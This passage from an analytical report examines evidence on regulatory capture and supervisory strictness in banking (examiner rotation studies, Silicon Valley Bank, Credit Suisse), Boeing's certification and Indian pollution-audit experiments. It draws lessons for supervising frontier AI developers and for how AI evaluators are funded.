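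Concern for the local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones was about 50 per cent wider. A one-standard-deviation fall in house-price growth widened it by about 20 per cent. A state official may hesitate to downgrade a bank if closure or sale to an outsider would cost local people jobs and credit. By Carpenter and Moss's test, such hesitation is capture only if the bank lobbied for it.

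The evidence on resources is weaker. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or employed more experienced examiners, had somewhat narrower gaps, but the training effect faded when the analysis included other measures. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. Examiners' ability to recognise a problem therefore seems to matter more than how many of them an agency employs.

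Agarwal and colleagues tested for a revolving door, in which officials go easy on firms that might hire them. They collected examiners' CVs from a networking website and calculated the share in each state who later found work in finance. States with many such moves were stricter, the opposite of what would be expected if examiners traded leniency for jobs. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that banks hire able examiners, who are also tougher. The result is evidence against a widespread trade, but it cannot rule out individual bargains, because a state average does not show whether a particular examiner went easy on a future employer.

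Lucca, Seru and Trebbi reached a similar conclusion in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), which uses a large collection of CVs to track the careers of state and federal regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This pattern fits the idea that strict enforcement teaches skills banks will pay for better than the idea that regulators trade leniency for jobs. It also supports Tarullo's doubt that banks prefer compliant recruits.

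State leniency was about 30 per cent greater for a bank one standard deviation larger. Dependence on fees could explain this, because state agencies charge banks in proportion to their assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for these examinations. But it could also be because large banks employ more local people, are harder to understand or can more easily afford to change regulators.

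### The state supervisors' objection

In March 2012, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the states' professional association, wrote to the four economists that their conclusion about capture was unsubstantiated and insulting to state officials (CSBS 2012). It also disputed the study's design, writing that state and federal examiners confer regardless of who leads and often attend the same meetings with a bank's managers. In a joint examination, the two agencies decide the rating together.

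That description complicates the comparison but does not explain the gap. If examiners consult each other, their ratings should move closer together, so the gap measured under rotation would understate how differently they would behave alone. Agarwal and colleagues found the same results when they left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which the agencies usually examine jointly. CSBS pointed out that in the 2012 version the FDIC had given more upgrades as well as more downgrades, but in the 2013 version state examiners account for 54 per cent of the upgrades at those banks.

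CSBS made a stronger argument when it rejected the presumption that a harsher rating must be correct. State examiners may know that a local industry is recovering, or may persuade a bank to fix a problem without a downgrade. The rotation shows that two sets of officials apply the same rules differently, but not which set is right about a given bank.

### Supervision with almost no supervisors

In 1983 an office relocation eliminated most of the supervision of mortgage lenders in one region of the United States. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines how those lenders behaved afterward.

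These lenders, known as thrifts or savings and loans, had two groups of overseers. One read the accounts and checked technical compliance. The other visited lenders, judged the quality of their loans and managers, and asked for corrections. The second group worked for regional banks, one of which covered five states from Little Rock, Arkansas. When the authorities ordered that bank to move to Dallas within months, 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. According to a 2018 draft by Kandrac and Schlusche, only two of those who remained worked in the field. They shared responsibility for almost 500 thrifts, whereas the normal limit later in the decade was three per supervisor. The number of examinations fell sharply and did not recover until 1986.

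For about two years, the region had something close to passive supervision under unchanged rules. Kandrac and Schlusche focused on the roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts there, which faced the same rules as federal thrifts elsewhere. Compared with thrifts in other regions, these thrifts raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points. They also grew faster and used accounting devices to inflate their reported capital. More of them later failed, the authorities took longer to close the insolvent ones, and the failures cost the insurance fund more.

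The property boom in Texas does not seem to explain this, because commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, did not change in the same way. According to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche, the authorities brought in 250 staff from other regions for six weeks in 1986. A 2017 version of their study reports that the extra risk-taking stopped after the outside staff arrived. The size of the effect may be specific to the period, because Congress had only recently allowed thrifts to make such investments and many had little capital to lose.

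The two Dallas agents may have been as strict as any in the country, so the study measures the effect of a lack of examination rather than differences between examiners, which the rotation study measures.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) examined a smaller change in attention among larger banks. Supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in their region, so two similar banks in different regions can receive different amounts of attention. The study matched such banks and compared them. Those that received more attention held less risky loans, had steadier results and were less affected by industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

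### Strictness during a crisis

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the same rotation to study the effects of strict examination in the 2008 financial crisis. Federal examiners usually take over once a bank is in trouble, so a direct comparison would make them appear to cause failures. The paper instead compares banks by whether a federal or a state examination was due next. If the state had led a bank's last examination before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the bank was due a federal one early in the crisis. The two groups had nearly identical average ratings beforehand (1.58 in both) and were similar in size, capital and profits.

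Examiners were short of time and concentrated on banks they had already identified as weak, so a downgrade at an early federal examination led to more scrutiny later. In a 2026 presentation covering 3,610 banks, Correia and colleagues estimate that stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, almost as much as the average failure rate of 3.4 per cent. Among the 116 banks that failed, it brought closure forward by about 430 days. It also reduced the insurance fund's loss by about 9 cents per dollar of the bank's assets, from an average of 22 cents, although this result is only marginally significant.

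The earlier closures fit the forbearance models, in which supervisors with less reason to delay close banks sooner. But some of the saving may come from strict supervisors closing healthier banks, which cost less to wind up. The estimates therefore do not show that every additional closure was justified.

Correia and colleagues also found that examinations improve the reports a passive supervisor would rely on. Banks often revise their published accounts just after an examination, and do so more often when federal rather than state examiners lead it. A bank within a year of failure had a 30 per cent chance of revising its equity downwards in the quarter after an examination. Equity at failing banks fell by about 9 percentage points of assets over their last five years, and about 4 of those points appeared only in revisions. Revisions can have other causes, but the difference between federal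 and state examinations suggests that examiners prompted at least some of them.

This weakens the automatic measures that Congress requires as a bank's capital falls. They depend on reported capital, which can look adequate until examiners make the bank recognise its losses. Only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had faced these measures first.

### Leniency over the business cycle

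Tarullo cites Beyhaghi and colleagues for the pattern that examiners are more lenient in booms, which is consistent with what supervisors have described. CSBS told the four economists that outside scrutiny in bad times produces a "bias to downgrade", so that an examiner finds it harder to leave a bank's rating at 2 than to downgrade it to 3.

The rotation study can be consistent with this, even though state examiners looked most lenient where unemployment was high, because it measures the difference in strictness between two examiners. Both may become stricter in a recession, with the state examiner changing less because local jobs are at risk. Together, the results suggest that examiners in general are too relaxed while risks build up, and that those with local loyalties are slower to react when losses arrive.

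Ratings show the same weakness in good times. They predict failure within a year very well, but they are worse than simple measures from banks' own accounts at predicting failure four to five years ahead. Correia and colleagues tested both on banks not used to fit the model. Ratings scored 0.66 and the accounts scored 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Rapid loan growth was an especially useful warning. Examiners evidently gave it too little weight, perhaps because a fast-growing bank usually looks profitable and has few bad loans yet.

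Staffing may add to the problem. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more regulators leave for private jobs during booms, so agencies may lose skilled people just as banks take on more risk.

### What strictness costs in lending

A strict examiner may cause a bank to refuse sound loans as well as bad ones. Agarwal and colleagues found no clear change in loan growth between federal and state examiners' turns. In the crisis, however, strict supervision reduced loan growth substantially. From mid-2008 to the end of 2013, lending at strictly supervised banks grew by about 6 percentage points less than at comparable banks, when average growth over the whole period was 14 per cent. The strictly supervised banks also had fewer branches and employees than they would otherwise have had.

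Some of the lost lending may have been worthless. Weak banks sometimes avoid recording a loss by renewing loans to borrowers who cannot repay. But lending to businesses also fell, and business loans had defaulted less often than other loans during the crisis. Correia and colleagues therefore conclude that some temporary forbearance can be sensible in a crisis, even though it lets insolvent banks survive longer.

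Stricter supervision can also increase lending. The OTS, the regulator Countrywide had chosen, had a reputation for laxity and was merged into the OCC in 2011. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2024) studied the savings institutions it had supervised. As Correia and colleagues summarize it, the new supervision prompted banks to correct weak management and poor lending practices, and they then lent more. They also cite European research by Altavilla and colleagues, which found that supervision reduced credit to risky firms but strengthened it for firms that were paying their debts.

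The harm from strict supervision thus seems to depend on its timing. A bank with spare capital can absorb a recognised loss and improve its lending, but a bank near its minimum capital requirement in a crisis must raise money or shrink. If so, a supervisor who is strict in good times will need to do less of this harm in bad times. None of the studies here tests this directly, because none follows the same banks under different degrees of strictness through both a boom and a crisis.

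### From many small banks to a few large firms

The rotation covers only banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and most are far smaller. In 1996 the average FDIC-supervised bank in the sample had assets of $95 million. Correia and colleagues caution that their causal results mainly concern community banks. The largest banks have no schedule of alternating examiners, so the method cannot measure how strictly they are supervised.

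Several causes of leniency should be stronger at larger firms. A state official who worries about the jobs at a small bank would worry more about those at a firm that dominates the local economy. Larger firms are also harder to understand. But state examiners were less lenient with publicly traded banks, possibly because market prices gave them another source of information. The study by Hirtle and colleagues suggests that closer attention can reduce risk at larger banks, but it compares levels of attention, not willingness to close a bank.

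Closing a small bank is also comparatively easy. Other banks bought more than 500 of the 557 banks that failed after 2000, usually taking over all the deposits, and almost every closure happened on a Friday. Supervisors have no similar routine for a firm too large for any competitor to absorb. CSBS complained that none of the largest banks that taxpayers rescued in 2008 had ever received a problem rating or a formal enforcement action. CSBS had an interest in drawing attention to federal supervisors, but the contrast with small banks still matters.

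Estimates of what strictness does also depend on having thousands of banks, so that unusual examiners and unlucky borrowers average out. Frontier AI developers, like the largest banks, are too few for this. A single official's judgement may determine how strictly the state treats a large part of the industry, and no comparable group shows what would have happened otherwise. The studies of small banks give good reason to expect that a supervisor's stance would affect how AI developers behave, but the effects could be much larger or smaller.

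## Inquiries into failed supervision

Inquiries into bank failures can show how officials supervise larger banks, which statistical studies mostly cannot do. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic, three sizeable American banks, failed in the spring of 2023. Agencies and inspectors general wrote six reports on the failures, which Tarullo calls essentially the public's first look at how examiners treat larger banks. Silicon Valley Bank is the best documented of the three because the Federal Reserve also released many of the confidential letters and ratings its supervisors had sent to the bank.

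### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. As start-ups raised more money, they deposited it there, and the bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts the uninsured share of its deposits at about 94 per cent at the end of 2022. The share for all banks was about 45 per cent. Federal insurance normally covers $250,000 per depositor, so anyone with more than that in an account has a reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. The bank's depositors also worked in one industry and often shared the same investors.

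The bank put much of the money into long-dated government and government-backed mortgage bonds. These bonds carry almost no risk of default, but their prices fall when interest rates rise, because newly issued bonds then pay more. The bank's bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in rates would cut their value by roughly 6 per cent. During 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 0.25 to 4.5 per cent.

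Under the rules for a bank of this size, the losses reduced its regulatory capital only if it sold the bonds, so it reported equity of about $15 billion at the end of 2022. At market prices, its equity was about minus $3 billion, according to a calculation by the economist Andrew Metrick that Tarullo cites.

Managers had plenty of warning. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review says the bank had exceeded its own limit on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers responded by changing their model's assumption about how long depositors would leave their money. Deposits that stay longer are a better match for long bonds, so the measured risk fell even though the bonds were the same. From July the bank also repeatedly failed its internal liquidity stress test, which estimates whether it could pay depositors in a crisis. Managers arranged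 some extra funding, but they also switched to less cautious assumptions. They also removed hedges against rising rates during this period, and the bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, together about 85 per cent of all deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March, and the FDIC later estimated that the failure cost the insurance fund about $16 billion.

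### What its supervisors did

Supervisors had often criticised this bank. From 2019 they issued 54 formal findings, and 31 were still open when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve published the open findings with their dates, and they show what examiners focused on. At least a dozen concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity. Only one concerned the modelling of interest rate risk, and it dates from November 2022, four months before the failure. Six concerned the bank's liquidity plans, limits, test design and internal oversight. None of the 31 titles refers to the size of the bond losses or the share of deposits that were uninsured.

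Tarullo came to a similar view from the supervisors' letters. The supervisors looked at the bank's process for managing liquidity risk but paid little attention to its actual liquidity, which was getting worse.

Some of the supervisory failure was honest error. Examiners of regional banks commonly judged funding by "core deposits", a measure that excludes brokered deposits and large fixed-term ones. Silicon Valley Bank looked stable by that measure because its huge uninsured accounts were neither brokered nor fixed-term. Examiners gave its liquidity the best possible rating as late as May 2021. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that examiners and the bank's managers seemed to assume depositors would stay out of loyalty. According to Tarullo, the inspector general also observed that supervisors were apparently reassured by the safety of government bonds, without considering how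 much less the bonds would sell for after interest rates rose.

Supervisors were slow to act even on problems they had found. They noticed weak management of interest rate risk in the examinations of 2020, 2021 and 2022, but until November 2022 they offered only written advice or spoken remarks. In November 2021 they issued the six liquidity findings, which they considered foundational, but they kept the bank's liquidity rating at satisfactory. This was partly because they had assigned the rating only that July, and some staff questioned whether they could reasonably change it so soon.

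When the bank failed its stress test in July 2022, supervisors accepted that the shortfall was merely "operational". The Federal Reserve reviewers concluded that the shortfall broke a regulation and that supervisors should have demanded immediate correction. In August 2022 supervisors downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017. They then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to correct the problems, which was still a draft when the bank closed.

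Senior officials did not foresee a crisis either. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the review, describes a January 2023 meeting of the group that compares large banks. According to the meeting notes, the bank's liquidity rating could still go up or down, depending on deposits. In mid-February, staff told the Board of Governors that the bank had significant safety and soundness risks, but the reviewers could not tell whether such analysis affected the bank's supervision.

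The Board's staff also grade the regional Reserve Banks on their supervision. Every year from 2018 to 2022, the staff rated the San Francisco programmes "Strong" or "Effective", the top two grades, and in 2022 they praised the "superior ability" of the team assigned to Silicon Valley Bank.

### The shift in stance

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, listed four main conclusions in his covering letter to the Federal Reserve (2023) review of Silicon Valley Bank. He wrote that the bank's board and managers failed to manage its risks, that supervisors did not appreciate how vulnerable it was, and that supervisors did too little about the problems they did find. His fourth conclusion was that weaker rules and "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy" had impeded supervision, partly by "promoting a less assertive supervisory approach".

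The evidence for the shift comes mainly from interviews. Staff repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on firms, to meet a higher burden of proof and to demonstrate due process. The reviewers found "no formal or specific policy that required this", and staff had inferred the expectation from internal discussions and observed behaviour. In response, they collected more evidence before acting, and sometimes did not act at all. In 2021, for example, they told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

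Pressure to spare firms a burden is a mild form of profit-sensitive supervision, since it pushes officials to consider the firm's costs. The reviewers wrote that it was "difficult to judge" how the changes had affected this bank, though the record and the interviews suggested that the changes "played a role". The abandoned memorandum is the most concrete example, but it concerned computer systems, which did not cause the failure.

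The change of stance is also hard to separate from changes in the rules. After Congress relaxed the law in 2018, the Board raised the asset threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. This delayed closer oversight of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Under the older liquidity rules, the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and would have had to act. Stance added to the effect of the new rules. Work on the bank did not increase as it approached the $100 billion threshold, partly because leaders in Washington worried that supervisors would "pull forward" requirements meant for larger banks. The hours scheduled for supervising the bank fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

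Barr had a stake in these conclusions. The reviewers had not supervised the bank, but he oversaw their work, and the 2019 rule changes had taken place under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, as KQED reported. Barr had held the post since July 2022, so most of the delay over the final memorandum occurred during his tenure. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by the anonymous banking regulation writer bankregblog, called the conclusions about diminished supervision the review's most interesting and most nebulous. *Post-mortem reports on bank failures highlight supervisory missteps, call for changes* (2023), in the banking industry's ABA Banking Journal, instead drew attention to the admission that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

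The inspector general, who is independent of the Board's leadership, emphasized different problems in a September 2023 report: supervision had not adapted to the bank's growth, the handover from the regional-bank team to the large-bank team had gone badly, and examiners should have looked harder at interest rate risk. None of these findings is about stance, but the inspector general did cite the relaxed framework of 2018 and 2019 as one reason supervision failed to adapt, along with too few examiner hours, too little experience of large banks and the pause in examinations during the pandemic. Tarullo also sees signs in the report that leaders had made formal enforcement harder to start.

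Neither inquiry presented the failure as a case of capture, and the reviewers found no evidence of unethical behaviour by supervisors. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco until the collapse. This attracted suspicion, but Federal Reserve policy keeps such directors out of supervision.

### Congress and the 2006 lending guidance

The 2006 guidance on commercial property lending shows how supervisors can come under pressure from outside the banking industry. Members of Congress began complaining soon after the agencies proposed it, well before the September hearing, although it would have set no binding limit. Timothy Long, the OCC's chief examiner, said after the crisis that telling banks to stop lending at the height of a boom "is hard to do".

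Congress could not have punished the agencies by cutting their budgets, because they fund themselves outside the annual appropriations process. The agencies issued the guidance in December 2006 despite the hearing. The case is therefore good evidence of pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure changed the outcome. The pressure might have made examiners less willing to apply the guidance firmly, but the public record would not show this.

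### Credit Suisse and the limits of persistence

Credit Suisse went through years of scandals and losses before depositors fled and the Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS in March 2023. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, published its own account that December. It had carried out more than 100 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and recorded nearly 400 points on which the bank needed to act. It had also repeatedly opened enforcement proceedings. FINMA argued that it had used its legal powers to the limit, and asked for new ones, including the power to impose fines.

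A Swiss parliamentary inquiry, which reported in December 2024, was more critical of FINMA. It held the bank's managers responsible for the collapse but faulted FINMA for granting relief in 2017 that let the parent bank value its subsidiaries generously when calculating its capital. Without that relief, the parent would later have fallen short of its capital requirements. FINMA thus used its power over the bank's capital leniently, even as its examiners sent the bank repeated demands. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors likewise criticised it often, with 31 findings open, but did little to compel it to change.

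### Boeing and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft are safe, but it has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's employees did this for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new flight-control software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

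An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to independently assess Boeing's plan for certifying it. Investigators for the US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information. They also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which about four in ten responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure.

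Those employees acted for the FAA while the company paid their wages. But delegation alone cannot explain the crashes, because the FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer. Congress kept the system, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on the agency's behalf.

### Learning from failures alone

Because these inquiries happen only after failures, they cannot show how often the same conduct did no harm. Other examiners may have delayed a downgrade for a year at a bank that recovered, and no inspector general would have reviewed their decision.

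Hindsight makes this worse, because in 2021 a supervisor could reasonably have doubted that interest rates would rise as fast as they did in 2022. When Tarullo asked a former senior supervisor what had gone wrong at Silicon Valley Bank, the supervisor answered, "Everything". If everything went wrong, a single case cannot show which fault mattered. The Federal Reserve's reviewers conceded that they could not easily divide the blame among managers, rules, supervisors and events.

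The reports also leave out most of what supervisors said to each other. Tarullo points out that a reader often cannot tell whether an examiner raised the right concern and a superior overruled it, or whether nobody raised it. Reviewers also choose which facts to publish, and may want to protect or blame a particular office.

These objections apply less to some of the evidence. Supervisors wrote the dated findings before anyone knew the outcome, and the comparison with similar banks shows that Silicon Valley Bank stood out at the time. Inquiries into different failures have also reported similar faults. According to the Federal Reserve, a report written after the 2008 crisis described supervisors who reviewed risk processes instead of the risk itself, waited for consensus, and deferred to banks, particularly in profitable periods.

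### Tarullo's structural account

Tarullo thinks such faults recur whoever is in charge, because of how supervision works. He points out that banks contest excessive demands, while almost nobody notices neglect. People living beside a polluted river soon complain if inspectors are lax, whereas analysts and investors knew about Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses but had no particular reason to report them to regulators. An agency's leaders have much the same problem with their own staff, because banks will complain to them about an overbearing examiner but not about one who has missed something.

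Supervisory work has also grown faster than the number of examiners. The combined assets of the five largest American bank holding companies rose from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation, while the number of OCC examiners rose by about 27 per cent. Modern banks also trade complicated derivatives, and reading loan files at a small bank does little to prepare an examiner to judge them. In its own report on Signature Bank, the FDIC blamed both unfilled posts and a lack of suitable skills.

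Examiners who do find something must decide whether to press it. Those whose superiors reject a finding lose standing with colleagues. The bank may also hear of the rejection and start to ignore them, knowing that the agency will not back them. So examiners avoid raising matters they think leaders dislike, and may keep quiet even where leaders have expressed no view. This fits the dropped memorandum of 2021, when staff acted on a guess about what policymakers would pursue.

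Leaders can exploit this caution. To weaken a capital rule openly, an agency must publish a proposal and answer comments. If its leaders demand more proof before any enforcement action, or tell staff to be less strict, the rule stays the same on paper while banks take more risk. Tarullo calls this "stealth deregulation". Banks complain that the same secrecy lets supervisors tighten requirements without due process. He accepts that this can happen, but notes that a bank at least knows when supervisors have done this to it.

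Tarullo claims that even leaders who want strict supervision can cause failures by adding to examiners' list of priorities. Events at Silicon Valley Bank are consistent with this claim, since the final memorandum moved slowly even under Barr. But Barr had been in office for only eight months, and an agency's habits may take longer to change. Comparing examiners who have long lists with those who have short ones would test the claim more directly, but Tarullo has no such comparison.

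After 2008 the Federal Reserve tried to address this problem at the eight American banks it considers most important to the global financial system. It set up committees in which supervisors of different banks met economists and market specialists, and could raise a worry informally before pursuing it formally. Tarullo thinks this arrangement is better placed to find unfamiliar risks, but participants told him that it had begun to grow rigid. Extending it to thousands of other banks would require far more skilled people than the agencies have.

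He is less persuaded by accounts in which examiners come to think like bankers or want an easy life. He grants that this happens to some individuals but doubts that it explains the general pattern. The deference described in the report written after the 2008 crisis grew when banks were profitable, as it would under cultural capture, which is a reason to take the idea more seriously than he does. Fear of an unsupportive superior could produce the same pattern if leaders are least willing to challenge banks in good years. Both explanations may be right.

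### The easing of 2025 and 2026

Supervision became more lenient again in 2025. Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as vice chair, said in a June 2025 speech that examiners should focus on material financial risks and give less attention to process and documentation. The narrower standard for matters requiring attention and the planned cut in the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff are part of the same programme. In April 2026 senior officials began requiring specific approval for "horizontal" reviews, in which examiners compare one practice across several banks. Tarullo judges that the agencies have given the banks essentially everything they asked for.

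The banks' case draws on the inquiries themselves. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examination had come to resemble management consulting. He argued for directing examiners to the core financial risks that had brought down Silicon Valley Bank, rather than simply toughening supervision or adding rules. The dozen or more open findings about technology and data support his view, and so does the inspector general's observation that supervisors of large banks tend to focus on risk management and its processes. Tarullo concedes that examiners sometimes issue notices about trivial matters or insist on one "best practice" when a bank's own method works as well.

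But process and financial risk are hard to separate. Silicon Valley Bank's managers changed the assumptions in their model to escape a bad result. This was a failure of process, and Tarullo considers it as plain a warning as a supervisor could get. An examiner who looked only at reported capital would have thought the bank was healthy.

The Federal Reserve's new rating system for large banks, adopted in November 2025, illustrates the risk. A bank can now count as "well managed" with a deficient rating for governance and controls, provided that its capital and liquidity ratings are satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank received that combination of ratings in August 2022, seven months before it failed. The deficient rating meant that it was not well managed under the old system, but it would have counted as well managed under the new one.

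The agencies' capital proposal of March 2026 is more lenient overall than an abandoned 2023 version, but it would still require more banks to deduct falls in the market value of some securities from their capital. Some losses of the kind Silicon Valley Bank accumulated would then appear in banks' reported capital even if no examiner noticed them.

Political control over the agencies is also growing. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect Federal Trade Commission leaders from dismissal by the president. Tarullo expects the reasoning to apply to the FDIC, though the Court indicated in a companion case that the Federal Reserve is exempt. Elected politicians usually gain more from lending now than from preventing a crisis after they leave office, so he expects officials whom the president can dismiss to supervise even more leniently.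 This will be hard for outsiders to check because they cannot tell, for example, whether the "process" work that examiners now skip includes testing the models banks use to estimate their own losses.

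## Experiments on auditors, and who pays AI evaluators

Unlike the examiners who supervised Silicon Valley Bank, many private auditors depend for their income on the firms they check, because the firm chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Inquiries into scandals cannot easily show how much this dependence matters, since an auditor who missed something may have been careless or deceived. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested its effect directly by changing how some auditors were chosen and paid.

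### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards look strong on paper. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, audit teams must renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator can disqualify an auditor who files false reports.

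Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were failing. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors were probably skipping measurements and inventing the results.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors'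 pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

Late in the second year the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of airborne-particle readings above the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the back-check readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

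The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the drop cannot be due only to more honest auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarge the estimate, which falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1 per cent of readings. Honest audits might have changed little under a regulator that ignored them, but this one was willing to punish. In the year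 before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

Each plant under the new system got all the changes together, so the trial cannot show which ones worked. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately. They also expected the effect of each change to depend on the others. An auditor on a fixed fee would still gain from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire. An assigned auditor could not afford to take the measurements if the fee were too low. Without back-checks, a plant could pay the auditor privately for a good report.

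The evidence about individual parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a back-check of one of their clients there, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

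### More inspections, chosen at random

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a second trial in Gujarat, this time with the regulator's own inspectors, and reported the results in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The regulator normally chose which plants to inspect, but the extra inspections in the trial went to a random group of plants, doubling their inspection rate. These plants complied only slightly more often.

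The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. Since the trial changed both the number of inspections and how they were chosen, the economists used a model to separate the two effects. They estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. When it could choose, the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. It still had poor information about which plants polluted most, so better monitoring would have helped it target more accurately.

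More inspections therefore do little if officials cannot direct them to where they expect trouble. This supports giving supervisors discretion, at least over where to look. A supervisor of frontier AI developers would oversee only a few companies, so its most important choices would probably be which models, training runs or safety measures to examine inside each company.

### Regulators that live on fees

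Some public regulators also depend on the firms they oversee for income. American banks can change regulator by changing their charter, and several of the agencies that issue charters charge banks fees, so they lose income when a large bank leaves. The Office of Thrift Supervision courted Countrywide before the lender left the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and collected its fees afterwards. The insurer AIG, which the government had to rescue in 2008, brought its business outside insurance under the same agency by buying a small savings institution.

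These examples show how competition for charters can reward leniency, but people remember them because the firms got into trouble. They also don't show whether an agency was lenient because of the fees or because it sincerely believed in light supervision. The study of alternating bank examiners has a similar limitation, because fees were only one of several differences between the state and federal agencies.

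Most American brokerages that deal with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokerages under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical commentary on AI regulation, reports that regulatory fees on members provided $958.8 million of FINRA's $1.62 billion operating revenue in 2024. The commentary also cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. He found sanctions against only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering, and he called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure.

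Eighteen is low for six years that included a financial crisis, but it does not show that FINRA was lenient because its members fund it. The SEC may have handled the more serious cases, and misconduct in a merger is harder to notice than a broker cheating a retail customer. FINRA's members also cannot take their fees to a rival regulator, as Countrywide could, so if they influence FINRA, they must do so in some other way.

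### How AI evaluators earn their money

Outside evaluators of AI have no settled system of funding, and some work under contract to the developers they assess. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and the behaviour of its models. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

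This arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat, because the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing this one more easily than a small evaluator could. But a consultancy may also hope to sell the developer other services. For much the same reason, American law restricts what else financial auditors may sell to their audit clients.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard evaluators worry about being too critical. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she recalls them saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, and she did not name an evaluator or a finding that anyone had softened. But she describes the same incentive that the Gujarat trial removed by assigning auditors at random.

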